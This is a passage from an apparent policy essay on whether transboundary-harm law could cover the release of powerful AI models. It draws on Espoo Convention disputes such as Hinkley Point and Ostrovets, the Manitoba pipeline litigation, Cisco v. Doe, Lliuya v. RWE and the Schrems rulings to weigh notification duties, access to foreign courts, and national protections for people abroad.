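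Article 4 requires the state of origin to hand over its assessment. An appendix lists the minimum contents: the likely effects and their severity, reasonable alternatives including not going ahead, the methods and assumptions behind the predictions, gaps in knowledge, and a summary for non-specialists.

The public in the affected state can then comment, which goes beyond what the court found in Pulp Mills. Article 2 requires the state of origin to give that public an opportunity equivalent to the one its own public has. Their comments go to the authority making the decision, either directly or through the state of origin.

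The governments then consult under Article 5 on ways to reduce the harm and on alternatives, again including doing nothing, within a time limit they agree on at the start. Under Article 6, the state of origin must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the consultations, and send the affected state its final decision with the reasons. Article 7 lets either state ask for monitoring once the project is running, and a state that finds significant harm must tell the other immediately.

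An affected state can't block the project at any point, but in return it gets information, time and reasons it can dispute.

### Hinkley Point C

On 19 March 2013 the British government approved two large reactors at Hinkley Point, on the coast of Somerset. The developer was EDF, which the French state owned, and British ministers wanted the plant so much that they promised EDF a fixed price for its electricity for 35 years. British officials also screened the project for effects on other countries. They considered a severe accident so improbable that no significant effect abroad was likely, and therefore saw no need to notify any foreign state.

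The convention's Implementation Committee, which examines whether states comply, received complaints from Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, and Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament. Energy Voice reported that the site was about 150 miles from the Irish coast and that an early letter from the committee referred to a "profound suspicion of non-compliance". The disagreement was largely over the word "likely". Britain focused on how improbable an accident was, while the committee considered the possible consequences and concluded that Britain should have notified other states because nobody could exclude significant harm abroad if an accident happened.

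Neither complaint came from a government. Friends of the Irish Environment also had a grievance against the Irish government, according to An Phoblacht (2016), an Irish republican newspaper. When the committee wrote to the Irish government, the reply mentioned a report by Ireland's radiation protection institute but left out the effects the institute had predicted in Ireland after a major release. A duty to notify states protects people only if their state is willing to speak up, and Ireland had good reasons to avoid a dispute with its largest neighbour over a remote risk.

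The committee recommended that Britain discuss with possibly affected countries whether notification would still be useful. In March 2017 it asked Britain to suspend work in the meantime, according to The Energy Mix's *UN Tells UK to Consult EU Neighbours on Hinkley Site Impacts* (2017). Work continued, and that June the treaty's parties met in Minsk to adopt the committee's findings against several countries but endorsed none of them. Seman (2017), an anti-nuclear campaigner, called this unprecedented.

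In a letter to Germany a month later, *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017), the British energy ministry (BEIS) denied any breach and pointed out that the parties had not endorsed the finding. But it enclosed current environmental information, gave Germany twelve weeks to comment, and promised to publish a summary of the comments with a British response. It also promised to tell Germany of any later application to change the project materially, even if British officials expected no significant effects abroad. Britain had approved the plant more than four years earlier, however, and did not intend to reopen that decision.

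In February 2019 the parties finally adopted a compliance decision on Hinkley. They adopted most decisions at that meeting by consensus, but this one and one on Belarus needed a vote and passed by a three-quarters majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019).

British practice changed for the next plant, Sizewell C in Suffolk. The Planning Inspectorate's *Regulation 32 Transboundary Screening* shows that officials screened the project three times. They identified the Netherlands for notification in 2019, but no country in June 2020 or in 2021. The government still notified Ireland on 8 July 2020, nine days after the second screening, and Irish planning authorities ran a nationwide consultation, as Fingal County Council's *Transboundary Environmental Public Consultation* records. Irish people could therefore comment before ministers approved the plant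 in 2022, even though the British government thought harm to them unlikely. The complaints over Hinkley probably contributed to the earlier notice, though they changed nothing at Hinkley itself.

### Ostrovets

Unlike Britain, Belarus went through most of the steps. It chose to build its first nuclear power station at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. The Belarusian state would own the plant, and Russia would build it and lend the money. Belarus notified Lithuania, sent an assessment and held a public hearing in Vilnius in 2010. Lithuania complained to the committee the next year, asking among other things why the plant had to be so close to its largest city.

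The parties were supposed to decide the case at their 2017 meeting in Minsk, the Belarusian capital, but postponed it along with the others. In February 2019 they found Belarus in breach. According to Charter97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP* (2019), the assessment "refers to alternative locations" but gives too little information on why Belarus chose this one.

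Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that the convention contains no test of "sufficient" information and that the committee had never explained what was missing. The first objection has some force, because the treaty asks for a description of reasonable alternatives "where appropriate" and doesn't specify how full the description has to be. But if any description is enough, a state of origin can meet the duty with a paragraph written after it has chosen the site, which is roughly what Lithuania accused Belarus of doing.

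The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020, 21 months after the finding, and a second followed in 2023. Lithuania stopped buying Belarusian power. The Espoo Convention Implementation Committee was still collecting annual reports from both countries in 2023. In October 2026 Lithuania trained staff to deal with radioactive contamination 30 kilometres from the plant, according to Pozirk's *Lithuania holding nuclear safety drill near Belarusian border* (2026).

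The process failed at different steps for Hinkley and Ostrovets. Britain skipped notification because of how it interpreted one word in the treaty, while Belarus gave notice but treated the remaining steps as a formality. In both cases, the treaty's bodies reached a clear finding years after the key decision and could do little except ask for reports.

A government accused of breaking the convention can also resist the finding, because it is one of the parties that adopt it. In November 2025 the committee found that France had broken the convention by extending the life of an old reactor, Tricastin 1, without a cross-border assessment. Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) notes that the parties still had to confirm this at their meeting in December 2026. A week before the meeting, campaign groups accused France of planning to block the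 finding, in a statement carried by nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026). They said the committee had found the same fault with 13 other French extensions.

### The same steps for a model release

The convention can't apply to AI because software is not on its list, the two main home governments are not parties, and it covers only effects with a "physical origin" in another country. A home government could still copy the procedure voluntarily, or states could write it into a new agreement. The table compares each step with the American process as it stood in late 2026.

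| Espoo step | Equivalent for a model release | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The home government uses test results to judge whether the model could do serious harm abroad | The NSA's threshold measures how well a model hacks. Nobody has to estimate the effect on any particular country |
| Notification | Foreign governments get the test results, the planned form of release and a deadline for replying, before the first partners get access | "No later than its own public" is too weak a backstop, because the American public often learns of a model at launch |
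| Documentation | The developer hands over a draft of its safety report, with alternatives such as a smaller launch or none | Developers usually publish these reports once they have already decided to release |
| Comment by the public abroad | People in other countries comment on a plain summary | The convention promises foreigners only what citizens get, and Americans have no chance to comment on a release |
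| Consultation | Governments discuss a delay for patching, stricter filters or a smaller first group of users | Someone has to be responsible for the decision, and the White House says the companies are |
| Decision with reasons | The home government publishes its decision and answers the main objections | The review produces no published decision |
| Monitoring | Developers send reports of misuse to affected states as well as to the home government | A developer can change a model it hosts. It can't change open weights after release |

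Some of the steps in the table need only political will. Consultation suits a hosted model fairly well because a developer can adjust a release in more ways than an engineer can adjust a finished reactor. The developer can tighten a filter, add users in stages or hold back one function. Monitoring also suits a hosted model. In June, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity to the US government, and it could send versions of those reports to other governments.

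The lack of an official decision is harder to overcome. Espoo defines a proposed activity as one that is "subject to a decision of a competent authority", meaning that it needs official permission, as every nuclear plant does. When a White House official insisted in July that OpenAI needed no permission to release GPT-5.6, the official was in effect placing the release outside the treaty, even if the United States ratified it and the parties added AI to the list. A duty to notify would therefore need a trigger other than a permit. The most likely one is the moment when a developer gives its model to the government for review, provided that developers keep volunteering to do so.

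Secrecy is another obstacle. Espoo lets states protect military and commercial secrets, and a reactor's neighbours can do without most of them because they mainly need to know how much radiation could escape and which way the wind blows. With a hacking model, the details of the risk may be secret. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and a detailed account of the flaws a model can find would help attackers. Governments could share that account with a few trusted allies, but this would leave out most of the countries that now get no warning.

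The Espoo Convention covers a "major change" to an activity as well as a new activity, so it can apply to France's decision to extend the life of an old reactor at Tricastin. AI developers change their models constantly, and a new filter or a wider group of users can matter more than a new version number. The dispute over Tricastin suggests that any agreement on AI would need to define a major change in advance.

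### Which country is the affected one?

The duty to notify fits AI worst at its first step, identifying which states are likely to be affected. At Ostrovets anyone could see from a map who the affected people were, and even at Hinkley the argument was about a handful of countries downwind. Geography doesn't show who a model released in San Francisco will harm. If it helps criminals break into banks, its victims will be wherever the criminals find weak banks and money worth stealing, and nobody can say in advance that Ghana is a more likely target than Chile.

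So a home government could screen a model country by country, find significant harm unlikely in each one, and notify nobody, even if significant harm to at least one of them was almost certain. Espoo doesn't solve this problem because it excludes impacts that are "exclusively of a global nature". Its drafters were thinking of neighbours and left worldwide problems to other treaties. In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm also protects the climate, where the damage is worldwide and many states contribute to it. The opinion strengthens the case for a similar duty on AI, but it concerns the environment and doesn't specify whom a state would have to notify before a particular release.

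Harm from an AI model also differs from reactor pollution because it usually results from a person misusing the model, perhaps from a third country. If the weights are open, the attacker may run the model on a computer in the victim's own country, and it would be strange to say that the harm physically originated in the United States or China. Lawyers could answer that a government that allows the release of a dangerous tool should take reasonable care regardless of who uses it. But the Commission's articles require physical consequences. A hack that shuts down a water pump might meet that condition, but the theft of a million medical records probably wouldn't.

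The committee's reasoning on Hinkley suggests a way to avoid having to pick which countries to notify. If it is enough that nobody can exclude serious harm, then a government releasing a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, would have to notify practically every state. Notifying them all could be workable because a notice requires little of the government sending it. Britain notified Ireland about Sizewell without conceding that the plant was likely to harm anyone there, and a home government could do the same with a model. The trigger would be a rating of the model's capabilities, such as OpenAI's or the NSA's, so officials would not have to predict who would be harmed.

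Consultation is harder to extend to every affected country. Britain can discuss a reactor with Ireland and the Netherlands, but no government will hold separate talks with 190 others about every model, and a home government that consulted only a few would probably choose its allies. Regional bodies might speak for groups of countries. It is also unclear whether any of these talks could fit a release schedule measured in weeks.

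Notifying some affected states could increase the danger. While telling Lithuania about a reactor does not make the reactor more dangerous, a government that runs its own hacking units could use advance notice of an unreleased model's abilities to prepare to use the model or try to steal it. Notice could be limited to a bare warning for most states, with test results shared only with governments that agree to protect them. The warning would still give hospitals and power companies time to patch their systems.

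A duty to notify and consult affected states could hurt foreigners who want access to a model. A consulted state may ask for a delay or a narrower launch, which would also hold up people in countries that wanted the model immediately. The duty also wouldn't have helped the users who lost Fable 5 in June, because it covers activities that a state allows to go ahead, not cutting off a service.

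## The view that the home country's reviews and courts should be open to foreigners

A duty to warn other countries works only if their governments use it and somebody can enforce it. Ireland's government said little about Hinkley Point, and Lithuania said a great deal about Ostrovets but could find no one with the power to make Belarus stop. Some lawyers would rather let foreigners go directly to the institutions that already control the decision. An official who approves a pipeline in North Dakota has to obey American judges, who can halt the work. If Canadians may comment on the project, sue when the official ignores their comments, and claim damages when the pipeline leaks, they have more power than the Espoo committee ever had.

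Medeiros (2007) argues that public international law cannot resolve the pollution of waters shared by the United States and Canada, and examines what happens when the two countries' ordinary courts hear these cases instead. Those courts must first decide whether they have power over the polluter and whether a national statute applies beyond the border.

This view depends on law that the home country writes for itself. Foreigners need both standing and a duty that covers them, because a judge who agrees to hear them can still find that the official owed them nothing. Most of the record concerns protection from harm, and people who want access to a foreign product have had much less law to rely on.

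### The 1979 order on effects abroad

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. An agency may still choose a harmful option, but a court can send the decision back if the agency did not take what judges call a "hard look" at the consequences.

The National Environmental Policy Act does not make clear whether agencies must consider environmental harm in other countries. President Carter partly answered this with *Executive Order 12114* (National Archives, January 1979), which requires them to consider significant harm to the oceans, Antarctica and any foreign country that has no part in the agency's action. A country that neither builds nor buys a frontier model fits that last description well.

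The order exempts most of what would matter to such a country. It does not apply to actions by the President, to intelligence activities and arms transfers, to export licences, or to anything done at the direction of the President or a cabinet officer when the national security or interest is involved. Agencies can change what they tell an affected nation, and when, for diplomatic, commercial or security reasons. The order defines "environment" as only the natural and physical environment, so damage to a banking system would not count. It also creates no right to sue, though a foreigner can complain to an agency that ignores it.

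The GAO, Congress's audit agency, noted in 1994 that the order exempted many major federal actions abroad. It also described a 1993 court ruling that applied the act to the burning of food waste at an American research station in Antarctica. The ruling worried officials because the act, unlike the order, lets people sue. But Antarctica has no government whose authority the act could infringe, so the ruling did little for people living in other countries. The Department of Defense still has a rule based on the order, and like the order, it creates no right to sue.

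### Manitoba's sixteen years in court

Foreigners have done better when a project is inside the United States and its harm crosses the border. The longest such case began with a shortage of drinking water.

Minot, in north-western North Dakota, has poor groundwater and too little of it. The federal Bureau of Reclamation and the state planned to pump more than three and a half billion gallons a year to the area from Lake Sakakawea, through a 45-mile pipeline. The lake drains south to the Gulf of Mexico, while the rivers around Minot drain north into Canada. The pipeline would carry water between two river systems with different fish, parasites and bacteria, and some of it would end up in the Souris River, which flows into Manitoba. The agencies planned to disinfect the water partly before it crossed the divide and finish treating it in Minot, on the side that drains into Canada. In September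 2001 the Bureau found that the project would have no significant environmental effect and didn't need a full study.

The Bureau was reviewing its own project, and the state wanted the project just as much. The province of Manitoba sued in Washington, D.C., on 22 October 2002. On 3 February 2005 Judge Rosemary Collyer ordered the Bureau to reconsider what might happen if the pipe leaked or the treatment was incomplete. On 15 April she issued an injunction that let work on the pipeline to Minot continue, because about 81,000 people were waiting for the water, but barred any construction that would limit the Bureau's choice of treatment.

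The Bureau published a new study in December 2008 that left out effects in Canada, arguing that the act did not require it to assess effects in a foreign country. Collyer rejected this argument on 5 March 2010 in *Government of the Province of Manitoba v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), ruling that an agency acting inside the United States must consider the "reasonably foreseeable transboundary effects" of its actions. She relied partly on 1997 guidance from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, and she called the Bureau's reading of her earlier order "rather breathtaking". In 2013 she stopped all further pipeline work until the Bureau had produced an adequate study.

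The third study came out in April 2015. The Bureau chose a plant at Max, south of the divide, that would remove solids from the water before disinfecting it, as Manitoba had recommended for years. On 10 August 2017 Collyer ruled that the Bureau had finally done its work, and lifted the injunction. She wrote in *Government of the Province of Manitoba v. Norton* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2017) that the remaining argument was a legitimate policy debate that "cannot be decided by a court".

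Manitoba appealed, then settled in June 2018. The North Dakota State Water Commission (2018) reports that the Bureau gave the province a seat on the team that will help plan how to run and maintain the treatment plant. iNFOnews' *Court action ends Canada-US legal battle over NAWS project* put the whole project's cost at $244 million. As of June 2026, the plant was expected to start up in late August, with lake water reaching Minot by September or October (Schramm, 2026, *Purchases approved as NAWS water nears*).

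Manitoba may not have won all of this by suing. The Bureau says it chose the stronger treatment to meet American drinking-water rules, after a comment from the Environmental Protection Agency, and that weaker methods would have protected Canada well enough. But North Dakota's own account, the Department of Water Resources' *Northwest Area Water Supply Continuing Progress* (2022), attributes the plant to a 1909 boundary treaty with Canada and to the study made during the litigation. Without the suit, the Bureau would probably have built what it approved in 2001, and Manitoba would certainly not have its seat.

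The state of Missouri did worse in the same case. It feared losing water downstream and sued on behalf of its residents, but the courts held that a state cannot do this against the federal government, which already represents those residents as Americans. Justia's *Government of the Province of Manitoba v. Bernhardt* (2019) records that the appeal court agreed, noting that Missouri had forfeited its argument about direct injury to itself. Being foreign did not keep Manitoba out of court, but it also had the money to pay lawyers for sixteen years, and the Canadian government filed a brief in the case. Without those advantages, a group of fishermen on Lake Winnipeg might have given up around 2006.

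### What has changed since 2023

Congress amended the environmental act in 2023 so that it no longer covers decisions whose effects fall entirely outside American jurisdiction. The amendment would not have stopped Manitoba, because the pipeline also affected North Dakota.

The 2025 changes matter more. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had bound every agency since the 1970s, effective in April. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and several have dropped the general requirement to publish a draft study for comment, so foreigners may have nothing to object to until the agency has decided. The withdrawal also weakens the 1997 guidance on cross-border effects, because it interpreted those regulations.

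On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on a planned railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. It told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. It also said that a flawed study does not necessarily require them to cancel the approval. The court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells and distant refineries.

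A province suing today would still have an argument, because the parasites would travel in the project's own water. It could also cite the 2010 ruling, although one trial judge's decision does not bind others. But it would struggle to get an injunction. Manitoba's influence came from one that lasted twelve years, and a judge who follows the Utah ruling could find the same fault and let the work continue.

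### Starship over the Turks and Caicos

In Manitoba's case, a government agency was building the project. Rocket launches are more like AI development, because a private company carries out the risky activity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses American launches and treats a change to the licence for SpaceX's Starship rocket as a major federal action subject to environmental review. The US government also has an interest in Starship's success, because NASA has hired SpaceX to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of it.

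On 16 January 2025 SpaceX lost contact with a Starship about eight and a half minutes into a test flight from Texas. The ship broke up, and pieces fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Atlantic. Islanders found them on beaches and roads, and one piece damaged a car. The local government first told people not to touch the debris in case it was toxic, according to Jamaica Observer's *US, UK probing Space X explosion debris affecting Turks and Caicos* (2025), and later confirmed that the rocket had carried no hydrazine, a highly hazardous fuel. SpaceX said the ship had stayed inside its designated corridor (Via Satellite, 2025).

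The FAA ordered SpaceX to investigate but did not suspend the licence. Seven weeks later it let the next Starship fly, and that one also exploded. In May a British official wrote to Lisa Kenna, an ambassador at the State Department, asking the United States to consider changing the launch site or trajectory of the ninth flight because of the danger to the Turks and Caicos, the British Virgin Islands and Anguilla. ProPublica obtained the letter.

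The FAA changed neither. For the 27 May launch, it took what ProPublica calls a more conservative approach, which included closing a stretch of airspace about 1,600 nautical miles long instead of 885 and scheduling the launch outside peak hours for air traffic. Later test flights used the same airspace.

These steps made islanders safer, at least in the air. But the FAA had a domestic reason for them, since the earlier explosions had forced American airline pilots to swerve and circle, and ProPublica found that one plane with 283 people aboard was running low on fuel. A new route or launch site would have cost SpaceX much more and mainly helped people on the islands. The British government asked for such a change as an ally, through diplomats, and had no right to an answer from the regulator. If a piece of debris had killed somebody, a 1972 treaty would have made the United States liable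 without proof of fault, but Britain would have had to bring the claim.

### Constitutional duties to foreigners in Germany

A constitution can bind a government more firmly than an environmental statute can, and Germany's constitutional court has applied the German constitution to people who have never been to the country.

The German constitutional court's first important ruling on this question, on 19 May 2020, concerned the foreign intelligence service, the BND, which was collecting phone and internet traffic between foreigners abroad. Foreign journalists complained that this could expose their sources. The government argued that the constitution's protection of private communications did not cover foreigners outside Germany. The court held that fundamental rights restrain German officials wherever they act, and that the law on foreign surveillance violated the constitution. It gave parliament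 until the end of 2021 to replace the law. The new law set up an independent body, with members who work much like judges, to check surveillance measures before the BND carries them out. The body works in secret, and its checks protect foreigners even if they never learn of the surveillance.

The second ruling was about harm done by another country. In 2012 an American drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family. The United States needs a satellite relay station at its Ramstein air base in Germany to control drones over Yemen in real time. The family sued the German government in 2014, demanding that it stop the use of Ramstein for illegal strikes.

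A court in Cologne dismissed the case in 2015. An appeal court in Münster held in 2019 that Germany must ensure that the Americans obeyed international law when they used the base, as Rešlová, in *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*, explains. A year later the Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision on the ground that the government had done enough through diplomacy, according to ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences*. (ECCHR is a Berlin legal group that supported the family.)

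The constitutional court rejected the family's complaint on 15 July 2025. According to AP's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025), the court accepted that Germany can have a concrete duty to protect foreigners abroad, but only where there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law. The family failed on the second condition because, DW reports, the court could not establish that the United States was using unjustifiable criteria to distinguish military targets from civilians.

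The journalists only had to show that German officials were interfering with their rights, while the bin Ali Jabers had to show a pattern of lawbreaking by another state, much of it secret. Someone harmed by a criminal who used a commercial AI model would be in a position closer to the family's, because the government allowed the harm but did not cause it. Someone whose messages an intelligence service reads with the help of a model would be closer to the journalists' position.

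American law gives neither person much basis for a claim. In 2020, a few weeks after the BND ruling, the Supreme Court wrote that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A developer's foreign users could therefore have a stronger claim to constitutional protection from German spies than from American ones.

### The Alien Tort Statute and Cisco

For a long time, foreigners' best hope in American courts was the Alien Tort Statute, a single sentence that Congress passed in 1789. It lets federal courts hear a foreigner's suit for a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". Congress was thinking of assaults on ambassadors, and for almost two centuries hardly anybody used the statute. In 1980 an appeals court let a Paraguayan family use it to sue a Paraguayan official for torture. Suits over abuses around the world followed, many against companies.

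The Supreme Court then closed this route in stages. In 2004 it ruled that judges could allow new kinds of claim only with great caution. In 2013 it held that the statute does not cover violations outside the United States. In 2018 it barred suits under the statute against foreign companies, which would include a Chinese AI developer. In 2021 it held that general corporate decisions in the United States are not enough to make a case domestic.

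*Cisco v. Doe* looked like a case the courts could still hear. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, alleged that the American company Cisco designed a surveillance system to help the Chinese authorities find them, and that the police then tortured them. They said Cisco's engineers did much of the work on the system in California. They sued in 2011, lost in 2014 and won on appeal in 2023. Cisco did not dispute that international law forbids the abuses and recognises liability for helping to commit them.

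On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. It held that judges may not create new claims under the statute, which leaves only the offences recognised in the eighteenth century: attacks on ambassadors, violations of safe conduct and piracy. The majority reasoned that such suits touch on foreign policy and that Congress, not the courts, should decide who may sue. It also held that a 1991 law on torture does not cover people who only help the torturer.

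Justice Sotomayor's dissent makes the strong point that Congress and successive administrations had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, so it is hard to see how a suit against an American company would have upset American foreign policy. The US government nonetheless joined the case on Cisco's side. The majority said Congress or the executive might still give the victims redress, though the executive's lawyers had just argued against them.

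Few of these suits ended in a judgment for the victims, but the ruling still matters. The majority itself acknowledged that many claimants had obtained large settlements. Companies settled because they could not be sure of winning, and the ruling removed that uncertainty.

### The farmer and the power company

German courts were more open to a claim that looked far less promising. Saúl Luciano Lliuya owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake that could flood the city. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, arguing that its emissions had helped to melt the glacier. He wanted RWE to pay about 0.47 per cent of the cost of flood protection, matching its estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. He relied on an ordinary rule of German property law that lets owners act against anyone interfering with their property.

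He lost in Essen in 2016, but the appeal court in Hamm agreed to hear evidence. Its judges went to Peru in 2022 and questioned experts for two days in March 2025. On 28 May 2025 they dismissed the claim because the evidence did not show a serious enough threat to that house. The court's expert had put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about one per cent.

EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025) shows that the court also found a claim like Lliuya's possible in principle. The distance between the power stations and Peru did not rule it out, and an owner in real danger would not have to wait for the flood before suing. RWE (2025) welcomed the result and warned that civil liability for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry. Verfassungsblog's *One Step Back and Two Steps Forward* (2025) reports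 that others celebrated the judgment as a "success without victory". The celebration may be premature, since other German courts do not have to follow the judgment and Lliuya received no money after nearly ten years. But he got a full hearing in a country where he had no vote, under a rule written for neighbours.

### What someone abroad could do today

Suppose criminals use an American model to break into the computers of a hospital in Accra and destroy its patients' records. The hospital had no chance to comment before the release, because the US review takes place on unpublished terms and the White House treats the final decision as the company's. Environmental law would not help, because a release that needs no permit is probably not a federal action, and patient records are not part of the natural or physical environment. If the government did require an export licence, the 1979 order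 would explicitly exempt the licensing decision.

After the attack, the Constitution and the Alien Tort Statute would give the hospital no remedy. It could still sue the developer in California under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products, which is mostly state law and does not depend on the victim's nationality. It would have to persuade a judge that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger, and that the criminals' decision to attack did not break the causal link between the model and the damage. The developer would probably ask the court to send the case to Ghana. American judges give less weight to a foreigner's choice of an American court than to a local's, and in 1986 a judge sent the claims of the Bhopal gas disaster's victims back to India.

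Proof would be even harder. Lliuya could estimate RWE's share of the harm from published emissions, but the hospital would need to know which model the attackers used, and only the developer has the logs. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, there may be no logs.

Congress could change this, but the bills that come closest were not written with foreigners in mind. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective products. Its only special provision for foreigners requires foreign developers to name an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. A bill that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same month would make developers submit advanced models for government testing, but it would leave enforcement to officials. Neither creates a right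 for people abroad to comment or sue. A hospital in Accra could not safely rely on a general right to sue either, because courts presume that an American statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives the hospital no claim, because only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it.

Foreigners who want access are in a weaker position. The users who lost Fable 5 in June were not parties to the letter that Commerce sent to Anthropic, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the court review that other agency decisions face. As an American company, Anthropic could have tried a constitutional challenge, but a programmer in Nairobi could at most have sued Anthropic for breach of contract, and Anthropic would have answered that the government had left it no choice.

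## The view that each country should protect its own people

The hospital in Accra would have a poor chance in a California court, but Ghana has its own courts and parliament. It could fine a developer that sells there, block its service, or withhold something the developer or its home government wants. On this view, foreigners should seek protection from their own governments rather than a hearing in Washington or Beijing. A government that controls its own market, or something else the developer needs, can set terms at home without being represented abroad, and the developer can decide whether to meet them.

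A government protecting its own people doesn't have to convince American officials that those people are at risk, or American judges that it has standing. It also answers to the people it protects, at least where they can vote. But it needs bargaining power and must be willing to use it for them.

### Market rules and prior informed consent

Most countries rely on rules that bind whoever sells in their territory. A Japanese carmaker that sells in Brazil has to meet Brazilian safety standards, which Brazil sets without asking Japan's permission. But the importing country has to write the rules, test the products and catch sellers who cheat itself, which is difficult if it has few inspectors.

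Prior informed consent moves some of that work to the exporting state. The Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, applies it to living modified organisms, such as seeds whose genes a laboratory has altered. Before the first shipment of a new kind of seed for planting, the two states go through these steps:

1. The exporting state notifies the receiving state, or makes the exporter do so, and describes the organism and its risks.
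2. The receiving state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and say which procedure it will follow.
3. It carries out a risk assessment, or makes the exporter carry one out and pay for it.
4. Within 270 days of the notice it approves the import, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions.

Silence doesn't count as consent, and a receiving state may refuse even if the science is uncertain. Grain for eating gets a lighter procedure.

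The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, covers hazardous chemicals that governments have banned or restricted. Once its members list a chemical, each has nine months to say whether it will accept imports. Exporting states must make their companies respect the answers, which helps small countries a lot because customs officers in much richer ones help enforce their refusals. A country that refuses a listed chemical must also stop making it for use at home and stop importing it from anywhere else, so it can't use the treaty to favour its own factories.

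Both treaties only help countries protect themselves, and they would be awkward to copy for AI. Developers of hosted models can already block service to particular countries, so they could comply with a country's refusal, but a model might no longer be at the frontier after a 270-day wait. The home government would also have to enforce foreign refusals against a company whose sales it wants. China has joined both treaties, but the United States has joined neither. Exporting countries that are members can still protect their trade, because additions to the Rotterdam list require consensus. Since 2006, a handful of governments, some with asbestos mines, have kept chrysotile asbestos off the list.

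### European data and American surveillance

The best evidence for this view comes from a privacy dispute in which foreigners gained rights against another state's intelligence services. The dispute grew out of EU market law, which since 1995 has generally barred companies from sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. In 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, declared that American companies in a scheme called Safe Harbour met this standard.

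In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much data the agency could obtain from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked the Irish data regulator to stop Facebook's Irish company from sending his data to the United States. The regulator rejected his complaint, partly because the European Commission had already approved the transfers. Schrems went to court, and on 6 October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice invalidated the Commission's decision in a ruling known as *Schrems I*.

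In 2016 the Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, which added an Ombudsperson in the State Department to whom Europeans could complain about American surveillance. On 16 July 2020, in *Schrems II*, the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled that decision too. *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), published by the court, explains that American law did not limit the surveillance programmes to what was strictly necessary, and gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court against the authorities. The Ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence services. Companies could still send data under standard contracts, but European regulators had to stop the transfers if the contracts could not give people "essentially equivalent" protection.

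The ruling gave Europe its bargaining power because both Facebook and the US government wanted the data to keep flowing. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend its transfers within months. Facebook and its home government shared an interest, as AI developers and their governments often do, but in this case a foreign court could threaten that interest.

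In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which required intelligence agencies to collect data only where necessary for a validated priority, in proportion to that priority, and with regard for everyone's privacy whatever their nationality. It also created a complaints process, described in the US Department of Justice's *DPRC Resources*. A European complains to a data regulator at home, which checks the complaint and passes it to a civil liberties officer in the US intelligence director's office. That officer investigates and can order a remedy. If the complainant is dissatisfied, three judges from a new Data Protection Review Court review the case, and their decision binds the agencies. A lawyer with a security clearance argues for the complainant's interests.

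The complainant doesn't have to prove that anyone spied on them. Americans' own lawsuits over surveillance have often failed because the plaintiffs couldn't prove this. But the court tells every complainant only that it either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, without saying which.

The order's limits on surveillance protect foreigners everywhere, but only people in "qualifying states" can file a complaint under it. So far those are the members of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, so a Kenyan cannot complain if the NSA reads her messages in breach of the limits. To qualify, a country must have safeguards for Americans' data and allow commercial data transfers to the United States, and its designation must advance American interests.

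In July 2023 the Commission accepted the new arrangement, called the Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. He argued that the review court depended on the executive and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* reports that the General Court accepted the review court as an independent tribunal and held that judicial review of bulk collection may come after the data is collected. The judgment confirms only that protection was adequate when the Commission made its decision in 2023, as *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), by Malta's data regulator, the IDPC, notes. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025,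 according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025).

American institutions have changed since 2023. President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the government consults on the review court's judges and which checks how well the complaints system works. Two of them sued. According to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic Data Transfers* (2025), a trial judge reinstated them in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the order in July. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss without cause members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices the companies in the framework. The EU's board of data regulators then asked the European Commission to review the arrangement, according to IAPP's *EDPB requests review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework following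 Trump v. Slaughter*.

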